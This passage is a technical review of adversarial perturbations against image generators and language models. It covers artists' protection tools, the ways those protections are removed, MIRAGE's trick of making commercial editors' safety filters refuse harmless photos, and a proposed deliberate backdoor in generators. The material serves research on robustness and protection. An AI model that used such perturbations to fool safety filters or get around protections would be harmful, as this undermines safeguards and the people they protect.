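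In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) compared GIFTbench with their own method, which adjusts a small added network instead of the noise. Human raters judged that 46.3% of GIFTbench's pictures and 78.7% of the other method's still showed the original object. They rated the pictures' realism, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.438 for GIFTbench and 0.750 for the other method. GIFTbench's lower scores would be expected if its noise had drifted, but Weissl and colleagues don't report the length of the arrays. The two methods also used different generators, and the raters saw GIFTbench pictures of only two objects, pizza and teddy bears.

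### Denoiser or decoder

An image generator can fail even when its starting noise has the usual length. Landolsi and Kahl averaged noise arrays that they had recovered from photographs by inversion, then scaled the average back to the usual length. The generator produced a sensible mixture when they averaged a few arrays, but the pictures broke down when they averaged dozens.

The cause is a small bias that the recovered arrays share. If each array is a common part $b$ plus independent noise, averaging $N$ of them shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt N$ but leaves $b$ as it was. Scaling the result back up then gives approximately

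$$z' \approx \sqrt N\,b + e',$$

where $e'$ is noise of normal strength. A bias of 0.05 that is harmless in one array becomes 0.4 in an average of 64.

To find out which part of the generator reacts to such a bias, Landolsi and Kahl added a constant offset of up to 0.8 to the top quarter of one layer of the latent array and subtracted it from the same area of another. When they did this after denoising, just before the decoder, only the top quarter of the picture changed, and the effect was hardly noticeable until the offset was quite large. The same offsets did more damage when applied to the initial noise. They conclude that the damage comes from the denoiser, which is sensitive to unusual statistics in its input, and not from the decoder. The conclusion rests on one set of example pictures.

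An offset of this kind can be tiny for each value and still be very unlikely to arise by chance in random noise. In an array the size of Stable Diffusion 1.5's, the top quarter of a layer has 1,024 values, whose mean typically differs from zero by about 0.03. An offset of 0.2 is more than six times that. But it would raise the variance of the whole array by only 0.005 and leave the overall mean unchanged, so SAGE's checks on the mean and variance would miss it. Offsets like this may have caused some of SAGE's distorted pictures, although nobody has tested this.

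Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models*, blame the decoder instead. During training, the encoder gives each latent value a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the decoder $D$ has to rebuild the picture $x$ from a random draw. For a small spread, the error is roughly

$$\|x-D(\mu)\|^2+\sigma^2\,T(\mu),$$

where $T(\mu)$ measures how strongly the decoder's output reacts to small changes. The easiest way to reduce the second term is to shrink $\sigma$ to almost nothing. The decoder then gets no practice with slightly wrong values. In a two-dimensional toy example, the latent values collapsed into a thin needle shape, and small errors during sampling pushed new points off it.

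Li and colleagues added a penalty that grows when the spread becomes too small. They tested it on generators trained on ImageNet. In one comparison, the variance rose from $10^{-8}$ to 0.06, and the statistical distance between generated pictures and real photographs fell from 23.12 to 18.90. The autoencoder (the encoder and decoder together) became slightly worse at rebuilding existing pictures.

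A larger spread can't explain the improvement by itself. In the same comparison, an older penalty also produced a variance of 0.07, but the distance was 23.18, no better than before. Each version also needed a newly trained denoiser, so part of the gain may come from latent values that are easier to learn.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Landolsi and Kahl added a constant offset to the initial noise, and a decoder might render that as little more than a shift in colour. Li and colleagues addressed irregular errors that build up during sampling. A decoder could tolerate the offset and still fail on these errors. Adding both kinds of change at both points in one generator would show how much each part contributes.

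SAGE's results show that the decoder can't cause all of the failures. The search found failures in GLIDE and DeepFloyd, which generate pixels without a latent decoder. When Stable Diffusion draws a convincing background but leaves out the requested object, its decoder has evidently worked properly, so the mistake must have happened earlier.

### Noise and prompt together

The same starting noise can cause trouble with one prompt and not another. In *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?*, Zeng, Hosoya and colleagues (2026) combined 700 prompts with the same ten seeds on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 7,000 pictures. They tried to recover each picture's initial noise by inversion, then generated the picture again from the recovered noise. They counted only failures to rebuild the original picture, which matter to people who edit pictures by inversion.

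Some prompts led to accurate copies with most seeds, and others failed with most seeds. For the prompts in between, the outcome depended on the seed. With the prompt "a plant against a wall", one seed scored 8.62 decibels and another scored 64.50. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, these scores correspond to typical errors of about 95 and about 0.15 per colour value, so the first copy was unrecognisable and the second was nearly perfect.

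The prompt alone explained 38.9% of the variance in these scores. The seed alone explained 0.56%, which means that none of the ten seeds was good or bad for prompts in general. The noise can still matter for a particular prompt. Most of the remaining 60% probably depends on the pairing of prompt and noise, because the sampler is deterministic and repeating a run should give the same score.

Zeng and colleagues also measured how strongly guidance pushed the array away from the path it would have taken with an empty prompt. This push averaged 24.28 for a group of easy prompts and 65.00 for a group of hard ones, so strong guidance seems to make inversion harder. But the strength of the push doesn't explain the plant result, because the two seeds had almost identical values, 22.26 and 22.14. A list of bad seeds would therefore help little with this kind of failure, though it could help with SAGE's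 distorted regions, where the noise spoiled the picture under different prompts.

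## Faint changes to pictures that an image generator edits or learns from

Users often give an image generator a photograph as well as a prompt. To make a variation, the program encodes the photograph and adds noise up to some step $t$, as in training. The denoiser then removes the noise, guided by the new prompt. A higher $t$ leaves less of the photograph and gives the prompt more influence. To change one region, the user marks it with a mask, and the generator redraws only that region.

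A generator can also learn a person, an object or an artist's style from a few examples. Textual inversion keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for an embedding of an invented word that makes the generator reproduce the examples, while fine-tuning changes the weights. In both cases, a faint pattern in the examples can spoil every picture the user generates afterwards.

### The encoder and the denoising process

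An attack can aim at the encoder or at the denoising process. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, tried both for PhotoGuard, a tool that protects photographs from unwanted edits. Their encoder attack looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the encoder $\mathcal E$ represent a photograph $x$ as if it were a plain grey picture:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le B}\ \big\|\mathcal E(x+\delta)-z_{\text{grey}}\big\|_2^2,$$

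where $B$ is the perturbation budget. Their diffusion attack instead compares the generator's finished output $f(x+\delta)$ with the grey picture:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le B}\ \big\|f(x+\delta)-x_{\text{grey}}\big\|_2^2.$$

In one example, a user has a photograph of two men watching tennis and asks the generator to show them at a wedding. After the encoder attack, the generator still drew two men in wedding suits, though with visible flaws. After the diffusion attack, the suits were gone too. The encoder attack damages only the information from the photograph, while the diffusion attack also interferes with the prompt's effect on the image. However, computing the diffusion attack's gradient through all the denoising steps needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte processor had, so Salman and colleagues used only a few of the steps.

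Salman and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a budget of 16/255 and compared 60 edits of altered photographs with edits of the originals. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the usual statistical distance between two sets of pictures, where higher means less alike. The FID was 130.6 for the encoder attack and 167.6 for the diffusion attack. Random noise of the same size gave 82.6, although they describe those edits as almost identical to edits of the originals. Much of that distance probably comes from the small sample, so the gaps between the three figures are more informative than the figures themselves.

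### Raising the training loss

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, developed AdvDM, which makes a picture hard for the denoiser to process. The denoiser's training loss is the error of its noise estimate, and AdvDM changes the picture so that this loss rises:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le B}\ \mathbb E_{t,\epsilon}\Big[\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\big\|_2^2\Big],$$

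where $z_t$ is the noisy latent array made from the altered picture $x+\delta$. The average over steps $t$ and noise $\epsilon$ matters because the picture's owner can't know which noise someone else's program will draw. Computing the exact average is impractical, so each round draws a new step and new noise, calculates one gradient, and moves every colour value by 1/255 in the direction that raises the loss. Liang and colleagues used 40 rounds and a budget of 8/255.

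Textual inversion adjusts its invented word to lower this same loss. If the examples contain an AdvDM pattern, the word that fits them best no longer describes the object. Liang and colleagues tested this by learning each word from five photographs. The table shows their results for aeroplanes at different budgets. Precision is roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble the examples.

| Budget | FID | Precision |
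|---|---|---|
| No change | 54.0 | 0.659 |
| 2/255 | 54.5 | 0.295 |
| 4/255 | 116.8 | 0.090 |
| 8/255 | 186.1 | 0.037 |
| 16/255 | 217.1 | 0.015 |
| 32/255 | 240.3 | 0.001 |

At a budget of 2/255, FID hardly changed, but precision fell by more than half. From 4/255 upwards, both measures showed severe damage, and raising the budget beyond 8/255 added comparatively little. More rounds also increased the damage, but 1,000 rounds took 167 seconds per picture instead of six and raised FID only from 186 to 212.

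AdvDM is hard to classify as an attack on either the encoder or the denoiser. Its objective concerns the denoiser, but in a latent diffusion model the gradient reaches the pixels through the encoder, so some of the damage may happen in the encoder.

### Shifting the average of the noise

A constant offset in the initial noise can ruin a picture, and an altered photograph can produce a similar offset during generation. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Step Vulnerability Guided Mean Fluctuation Adversarial Attack against Conditional Diffusion Models*, studied generators that receive a picture at every denoising step, for example to fill in a missing region. Their Mean Fluctuation Attack changes that picture $c$ so that the average of the denoiser's noise estimate moves away from zero:

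$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le B}\ \mathbb E_{t}\Big[\big|\mathrm{mean}\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c+\delta,t)\big)\big|\Big].$$

If every estimate is slightly too high on average, the errors add up over the steps instead of cancelling out.

Yu and colleagues also asked which step an attacker should aim at. An offset $\xi$ that arises at step $n$ changes the final picture by about

$$\frac{\xi}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}}$$

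if later steps don't correct it. The divisor is smallest at the start of generation, when the array is nearly all noise. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 it is about 0.07 there, so an offset would grow about 14-fold. This favours attacking early steps. But those steps are also harder to disturb, because estimating the noise is easy when the array contains almost nothing else. In their measurements, the shift that an attack could cause fell roughly in a straight line, and at the noisiest step it was only a fifth of its value at the cleanest. A perturbation made for one step also works best on the steps next to it.

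Yu and colleagues combined these effects in a formula, partly fitted to measurements, that puts the most vulnerable step about 80% of the way from clean picture to pure noise. Generation starts from noise, so it reaches this point after about a fifth of its steps. When they attacked individual steps in three models, the damage peaked near the same point, which is better evidence than the fitted formula.

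The table gives results for filling in large missing regions, with a budget of 8/255 and 70 rounds. Structural similarity equals 1 for identical pictures.

| Attack | FID | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 0.84 |
| AdvDM | 18.4 | 0.42 |
| AdvDM, most vulnerable step | 22.9 | 0.39 |
| Mean Fluctuation | 33.4 | 0.41 |
| Mean Fluctuation, most vulnerable step | 52.5 | 0.40 |

Choosing the step well also made AdvDM more damaging, so the vulnerability isn't specific to the new attack. Measured by structural similarity, though, all the attacks did about the same damage. The Mean Fluctuation Attack's lead in FID is probably due largely to colour, since it often made the generator fill the gap with purple or other out-of-place blocks. With medium-sized gaps, however, it also did more structural damage than AdvDM, lowering the similarity to 0.59 compared with AdvDM's 0.79.

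No one appears to have published a test of the Mean Fluctuation Attack on current image editors.

### Why owners alter their own pictures

In most of this research, the person who alters the picture owns it and wants the generator to fail. A photographer may want to stop strangers from editing a portrait to place its subjects in a fake scene. An illustrator may fear that a forger will fine-tune a generator on the illustrator's work and sell pictures in the same style.

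PhotoGuard serves the first purpose. The best-known tools for the second are Glaze and Mist. Anti-DreamBooth is meant to prevent fake pictures of a particular person, but it also works against imitation of a style. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that people had downloaded such tools more than a million times. Glaze changes a painting so that the encoder represents it as a painting in another style, while Anti-DreamBooth raises the denoiser's error, as AdvDM does. Some of the AdvDM researchers developed Mist. Hönig and colleagues call it an encoder attack, but *DCT-Shield* (2025) describes it as a combination of encoder and diffusion attacks.

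Nightshade, another tool for artists, relies on data poisoning. It works only if its altered pictures enter the training data of a large generator, where they damage the weights and can affect people who have never seen those pictures. A PhotoGuard perturbation needs no training and affects only edits of the photograph that contains it. Glaze falls between the two because it acts through fine-tuning, which is a small amount of training. Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, class it with Nightshade as data poisoning. But Glaze is meant to spoil only the forger's copy of the generator, and it doesn't depend on a developer collecting the pictures.

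### Simple processing that restores imitation

Salman and colleagues warned from the start that cropping, rotation or filters might weaken PhotoGuard. Two months later, *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) showed that ordinary JPEG compression could weaken it too, and that stronger compression did so more reliably. Liang and colleagues, however, found that JPEG compression weakened AdvDM only a little. Enlarging the pictures with a neural network weakened it more but didn't fully remove its effect.

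Hönig and colleagues ran a much harder test of Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They protected 18 pictures by each of five historical and five contemporary artists, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected pictures and, separately, on the originals. For each of ten prompts, five people compared a picture generated after fine-tuning on protected pictures with one generated after fine-tuning on the originals. The success rate is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the former. It should be 50% if the protection has no effect and close to zero if it works perfectly.

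The study's most effective single method added random noise to the protected pictures and enlarged them with a model trained to upscale noisy pictures. This removed much of the pattern and raised the median success rate above 40% for all three tools. The Glaze developers had criticised an earlier removal method for working poorly on contemporary artists, whose work is rare in training data. In this study, the success rates were 43.5% for contemporary artists and 42.2% for historical ones.

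Glaze gave weak protection even when nobody tried to remove it. With a standard fine-tuning program, people preferred pictures from a generator fine-tuned on Glaze-protected art over pictures from one fine-tuned on unprotected art in 30% of comparisons, although the developers' evaluation implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues traced the difference to small changes in the fine-tuning program and its settings, which an artist can't control.

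They also report that a forger who tries four methods on protected art and keeps the best result makes better imitations than one working from unprotected art. That comparison is unfair because the forger gets four attempts with protected art and only one with unprotected art. If all five pictures were equally good on average, the best of the four would win 80% of the time. The results for single methods are more reliable, but the judges were online workers rather than artists, and some styles seemed well protected only because the generator imitated them badly even from the unprotected originals.

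Hönig and colleagues found that version 2.0 of both Glaze and Mist still failed against their methods. Glaze's developers then released version 2.1, which specifically targets those methods. An update can't help pictures that are already online, because a forger may have saved copies with the old protection. The strongest argument against lasting protection is that a forger can choose a method years after the artist has chosen the perturbation.

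### Learned removal

Because anyone can run a public protection tool, an attacker can make pairs of protected and unprotected pictures and study the difference. LightShed, an attack published in 2025, does this. According to *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026), it learns the pattern that a particular tool adds to pictures, then subtracts that pattern. Leaving recognisable traces in every picture therefore helps the attacker too.

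A forger may not need specialised software to remove the protection from a picture. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) report doing this with ordinary image editors in eight case studies covering six protection schemes. More capable editors removed more of the protection, and in a study with human judges, Mist-protected pictures were more useful to a forger when cleaned this way than when cleaned with LightShed. Only three of the eight cases concern imitation of a style, and several others concern watermarks, so the count alone overstates the evidence about artists' tools. The researchers also tried to account for the cleaning step when searching for two kinds of protective perturbation, but the editor could still remove both.

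*DCT-Shield* notes that a larger perturbation budget helps a perturbation survive JPEG compression but leaves visible noise, which few artists or photographers would want in published work.

### Editors built on transformers

A protection can also fail when nobody tries to remove it. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* points out that owners compute a perturbation with one generator, but an ordinary user may open the picture in another. *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025) reports that pictures often lose their protection on models that weren't used to compute the perturbation.

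Newer editors such as Flux Kontext make this problem worse because they use the photograph differently. They are diffusion transformers, which divide the photograph and the unfinished output into small patches and process both together with the prompt. Each output patch distributes its attention among the prompt, the other output patches and the original photograph, in shares that add up to 1:

$$a_{\text{prompt}}+a_{\text{output}}+a_{\text{photo}}=1.$$

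An earlier protection, DeContext, lowers the photograph's share so that the editor can't use it. *Copying As Defense* (Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues, 2026) shows that the editor can still draw what the user asked for. If the photograph's share is 0.4 and the other two are 0.3 each, removing the photograph's share raises the others to 0.5 each, which gives the prompt more influence. Forcing the photograph's share to 1 leaves nothing for the prompt. When the researchers did this directly in only a few early layers of Flux Kontext, the editor copied its input. Given a black picture, it returned a black picture, whereas it still drew a new scene when they removed the photograph's share.

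Their protection produces the same effect by changing the pixels. It searches for a perturbation that brings $a_{\text{photo}}$ close to 1 for each output patch separately, because the average over the whole picture could be close to 1 even if the values for the face were not. In one full-length photograph, the face covered only 49 of 1,024 patches.

Across two transformer editors and two sets of photographs, an average of 81.4% of edits succeeded on unprotected pictures, compared with 43.0% on pictures protected by DeContext and 24.0% on those protected by the new method. DeContext was the best older method on average, ahead of PhotoGuard and a method that raises the model's error much as AdvDM does. A faint perturbation can therefore still make a newer editor fail, often by producing a degraded copy rather than a distorted picture. But about a quarter of edits still succeeded with the new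 method, and searching for the perturbation requires the editor's weights.

### Commercial editors

Picture owners can't obtain the weights of the most widely used commercial editors. Using an editor's public service to search for a protective change would take thousands of attempts, which Nasery and colleagues estimate would cost more than $50 per picture. They therefore tested whether protection computed on an open editor, Flux-Klein-4B, also works against commercial ones. They used PhotoGuard and two later methods designed to be more robust or to transfer better, all with a budget of 16/255.

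Protecting the pictures made Flux's edits worse but had almost no effect on edits by OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image or xAI's Grok Imagine. These editors still produced high-quality pictures, although some didn't follow the instruction. Such perturbations transfer much less well between editors than O-Attack's did between models that describe pictures. One reason may be that O-Attack used several public encoders, whereas these protections used a single editor.

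MIRAGE, a method from Nasery and colleagues, adds a faint perturbation to a harmless photograph so that an editing service's safety filter classifies it as forbidden material and refuses to edit it. In June 2026, it stopped more than 88% of edits on all three services. The refusal comes before the generator draws anything, so this result doesn't show that the generators are fragile. The method also depends on filters that companies can change without notice, and the results for Grok fluctuated within that month. An attacker who used four public image encoders to counteract the perturbation reduced the refusal rate to 12.5% on Gemini and Grok, though the edited person no longer looked the same. An open editor run on someone's own computer may have no filter to trigger.

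Salman and colleagues proposed a remedy that doesn't depend on transfer. Developers would offer a service that protects pictures against their own generators, and would train each new version to keep failing on pictures protected against older ones, which amounts to a deliberate backdoor. Artists would no longer be at a disadvantage from having to act first, but only against generators whose developers take part.

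## Why a small change is enough

A faint pattern added to a picture can make a model describe the wrong scene, while random noise of the same size usually does little. A good explanation has to account for both. Most explanations come from research on image classifiers and may not hold for language models or image generators.

### Many tiny shifts in the same direction

Goodfellow and colleagues start from the basic calculation in a neural network, the weighted sum. The network multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results, so a perturbation $\eta$ changes the sum by $w\cdot\eta$. If each value may move by at most $\epsilon$, the largest change comes from moving every value in the direction of its weight's sign:

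$$w\cdot\eta = \epsilon\sum_{i=1}^n |w_i| = \epsilon\,m\,n,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight.

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has $n=150{,}528$ colour values. If a model computes a weighted sum of these values with weights of size 0.01, shifting each value by 1/255 changes the sum by $150{,}528\times0.01/255\approx5.9$ when every shift matches the sign of its weight. When the signs are random, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical change is $\sqrt{150{,}528}\times0.01/255\approx0.015$. The matching pattern therefore changes the sum by $\sqrt n\approx388$ times as much, although both patterns shift every value by the same amount.

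If the sum is the difference between the scores of two answers, a change of 5.9 multiplies the odds by about 365, while a change of 0.015 shifts them by about 1.5%. The weight size of 0.01 is only an example. Smaller weights would reduce both changes in the sum by the same factor.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifting each pixel by 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They also trained larger networks on digits with random noise of up to the same size. These networks still misread 86.2% and 90.4% of digits with perturbations chosen to cause errors, about as many as a network trained without noise (89.4%). Random noise almost never points in the harmful direction, so the training included very few examples of harmful changes.

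The argument is a proof only for linear models. Many deep networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the possible inputs into regions and apply one linear formula within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a picture and its altered version lay in different regions, and that the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This rules out the strict version of the linear explanation. But neighbouring regions may still have similar formulas, so small shifts could add up across them.

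The explanation suits pictures better than text, where an edit usually changes only a few tokens and moves each one a long way.

### Useful patterns that people overlook

The linear argument explains why an aligned pattern is so effective, but not why a network's weights would respond to a pattern people can't see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose that such patterns help predict the label. They call these patterns non-robust features because a small perturbation can reverse them.

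In their definition, a feature is any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if the average of $y\,f(x)$ is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after the worst allowed change to each picture:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

Suppose two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, are equally common, and a feature that is always $+1$ or $-1$ matches the label in 90% of pictures of each class. The average product of feature and label is $0.9-0.1=0.8$, so the feature is very useful. If a small perturbation can set the feature to the wrong value in every picture, the average falls to $-1$. A model trained in the ordinary way still relies on the feature, because it raises accuracy and ordinary training doesn't penalise its fragility.

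To test whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly until a classifier gave it a wrong label they had chosen, then stored the picture under that label. To a person, the new collection looks mislabelled. They trained new classifiers on it and tested them on normal pictures with correct labels. The table shows the percentage of these pictures that the new classifiers labelled correctly.

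| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, random label | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, fixed wrong label for each class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing among the ten classes of CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. In the last row, every picture of a dog might carry the label "cat", so a classifier that relied on visible shapes would learn to call dogs cats and would do worse than guessing on normal pictures. The 43.7% accuracy in that row must therefore come from the patterns that the perturbations added.

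This could also explain transfer, because two models trained on similar pictures would probably learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that those that learned most from the relabelled pictures were the easiest to fool with perturbations made on the original model. The same reasoning may apply to O-Attack, whose perturbations worked on commercial models, but outsiders don't know what data those models' encoders were trained on.

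The experiments show that fragile, useful features exist, but not that they cause every failure. Ilyas and colleagues mention perturbations that did not transfer between models and from which a new classifier could learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such perturbations adversarial bugs and describes them as blind spots in a particular set of weights.

Researchers also disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of visible objects, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which would make them less alien than the original account implies. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful in general, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations of pictures from them alone.

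The closest parallel in text is Wallace and colleagues' finding that words such as "tv" could mislead a model because of their associations in the training data. A reader can see such a word but would have no reason to think it matters. No one appears to have published the relabelling experiment on a language model or an image generator, so the explanation remains a conjecture for both.

### Features that share directions

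Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, look for the cause in how a network stores its features. Much research assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's internal values. A network often stores more features than that space has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so the directions can't all be at right angles. Llama 3 8B, for example, computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 numbers.

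If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

$$a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It usually stays small because an ordinary input activates few features at once, but an attacker can activate many in a combination that real data never contains.

Suppose a network's reading is 1.0 for answer A and 0.2 for answer B. A hundred unrelated features each have a dot product of 0.05 with B's direction and $-0.05$ with A's. Raising each feature by 0.1 adds $100\times0.1\times0.05=0.5$ to B and takes 0.5 from A. B now leads 0.7 to 0.5, although the evidence for A and B has not changed. Small shifts add up here as they do in the linear explanation, but across features instead of pixels.

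Stevinson and colleagues built small networks that receive evidence for several classes and output the class with the most. Each network must represent this evidence in fewer dimensions than there are classes, which forces superposition. The task has an exact rule, so the researchers could recalculate the right answer after every perturbation and exclude cases where it had changed.

For a linear network of this kind, they prove that the best perturbation for turning class $j$ into class $k$ is proportional to $W^\top(w_k-w_j)$, where $W$ is the matrix that compresses the input, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. Perturbations found by projected gradient descent had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, compared with about 0 for random perturbations. The match is not very surprising, because in a linear network the predicted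 vector is also the gradient of the difference between the two class scores, and projected gradient descent follows a closely related gradient.

Stevinson and colleagues' results on transfer provide stronger support for the theory. As the arrangement of features in different networks became more alike, the success rate of perturbations transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. Attacks on image classifiers with an artificially narrow layer also had the structure the theory predicts. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable without it.

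*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports about twice as much interference in ordinary models as in models trained to resist attacks. The theory predicts this difference, but such training changes a network in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show that less interference made the models more robust. Language models clearly have the crowded representations that the theory requires, but it is still a conjecture that interference causes their wrong answers or makes an image generator leave out an object.

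### Growth from layer to layer

A change can also grow as it passes through the layers of a network. The Lipschitz constant describes the worst case. It is the smallest number $K$ for which

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le K\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$. Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing*, use an equivalent definition, the largest size that the function's gradient reaches anywhere.

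A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. If each of twelve layers has a constant of 1.5, the product is about 130, so changing the input by 0.01 can change the output by at most about 1.3.

This bound is proven, but it is often far too high. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal differences and halves vertical ones, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together the two layers leave every difference unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product is exact only if each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most.

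A small Lipschitz constant guarantees that small input changes have small effects. A large one, even if calculated exactly, doesn't show that a model is fragile in practice, because the constant covers every possible input. The model's output may change sharply for inputs that nobody would ever submit and only slightly for ordinary pictures. Luo (2025) observes in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* that earlier research focused more on limiting the constant than on the principles behind it.

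Some sensitivity is unavoidable. If two inputs lie 0.1 apart and their correct outputs differ by 1, the constant has to be at least 10. Krishnan and colleagues generalize this, proving that for certain kinds of loss and data, any model that reaches a given level of performance has a minimum sensitivity, and that reducing sensitivity below this minimum makes the model less accurate. In language models, some small edits should change the answer, such as swapping digits in a mathematics problem.

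### From one token to a different answer

In text, changing one character can produce tokens with very different or poorly trained embeddings. The change can therefore be large before it reaches the first layer, and later layers don't need to amplify it to cause a failure. But a large change doesn't guarantee failure by itself, since models trained on instructions coped well when Zheng and colleagues split text into tokens in unusual ways.

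Writing an answer creates further opportunities for a difference to spread, because one changed token alters the input for every later one. In a simple model of this process, the perturbation has a 0.5% chance of changing the choice of token at each step. The chance that it changes at least one token in an answer of 500 tokens is

$$1-0.995^{500}\approx0.92.$$

This calculation assumes that the risk is the same at every step and for every prompt, and that the steps are independent. In practice, the risk varies. At a temperature near zero, for example, a small shift in the scores changes the chosen token only where the top two candidates have almost equal scores. If half of all prompts had no risk and the other half had a risk of 1% per token, the average risk would still be 0.5%, but only about 50% of answers would diverge.

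Two answers can differ from the first word and both be correct, such as "The answer is 12" and "It's 12." A model can also recover from a bad start, as Qwen3 30B did when it wrote out a clean version of a garbled question before solving it. In other cases an error persists, as when models copied split variable names into their programs. Long answers make different wording likely, but whether they also make errors more likely depends on the task.

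### Repeated denoising and guidance

A difference can also grow or shrink over an image generator's steps. Over 50 denoising steps, a difference that grew by 5% per step would become about 11 times as large, while one that shrank by 5% per step would fall to about 8% of its original size.

Guidance can make differences grow. Suppose that a small change in the array shifts the noise estimate with the prompt by $A$ and the estimate with an empty prompt by $B$. With a guidance scale of $s$, the combined estimate then shifts by

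$$sA-(s-1)B.$$

At a guidance scale of 7.5, if both estimates shift by the same amount, $A=B=0.01$, the combined shift is also 0.01, so guidance adds nothing. If $A$ is 0.012 and $B$ is 0.008, the combined shift is $0.090-0.052=0.038$, almost four times their average. Guidance therefore amplifies a change in the array only to the extent that the two estimates respond to it differently. This calculation covers a single step, and later steps may reduce the difference.

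Ghane, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models*, report evidence that denoising reduces differences. They followed 10,240 runs of a generator trained on 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet pictures. The length of the array fell at every step, and runs that started from independent noise ended much closer together than they began. They take this as partial support for the idea that each step is a contraction, meaning it never increases the distance between two arrays, but they leave a proof to future work.

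The evidence for contraction is weaker than it seems. Denoising would tend to reduce the arrays' norms even without contraction, and two nearly identical arrays could both shrink while moving apart. Independent noise arrays also start far from each other, so comparing them provides little evidence about small differences. The same process could bring two arrays that start 1,000 units apart to 50 units apart, but move two that start 1 unit apart to 5 units apart.

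A generator could also shrink most differences and enlarge a few. That would fit both the gradual average changes that Song and colleagues measured and the failure regions that SAGE found in the starting noise. Some abrupt changes are probably unavoidable. If one noise array leads to a picture with an umbrella and another to a picture without one, the umbrella must appear or disappear somewhere along a gradual path between the two arrays. Generators seldom draw a partly formed umbrella, so that change is likely to be sudden. This argument is plausible, but it isn't a measured result.

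### Following a change through a language model

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared how six kinds of change affect the output and internal layers of small language models. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, on 300 passages from the text collection WikiText-2.

The table shows the results for the smallest GPT-2. Divergence is the edit distance between the texts that the model generated from the clean and altered passages, divided by the length of the longer text. It is 0 for identical texts. Loss measures how improbable a text is under the model, and was 3.92 for clean passages.

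| Change | Divergence, 5% altered | Divergence, 30% altered | Loss, 30% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.544 | 0.883 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.514 | 0.796 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.179 | 0.577 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.205 | 0.569 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.130 | 0.421 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.111 | 0.387 | 6.02 |

Random characters changed the generated text most, but random tokens raised the loss most, so the ranking depends on the measure. The percentages for characters and tokens also aren't directly comparable. If each character has a 5% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of at least one error, whereas replacing 5% of tokens changes one token in twenty.

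Chan and colleagues also compared random token swaps with swaps chosen by a search like HotFlip at the same positions. With 5% of tokens altered, GPT-2's loss rose to 4.81 for random swaps and 5.38 for searched ones. With 30% altered, it rose to 8.52 for random swaps and 11.03 for searched ones. Searched swaps did more damage in all six models, but in GPT-2 random swaps caused more than 60% of the increase in loss that searched swaps did. In the linear picture example, by contrast, random shifts had only 1/388 of the effect of aligned ones.

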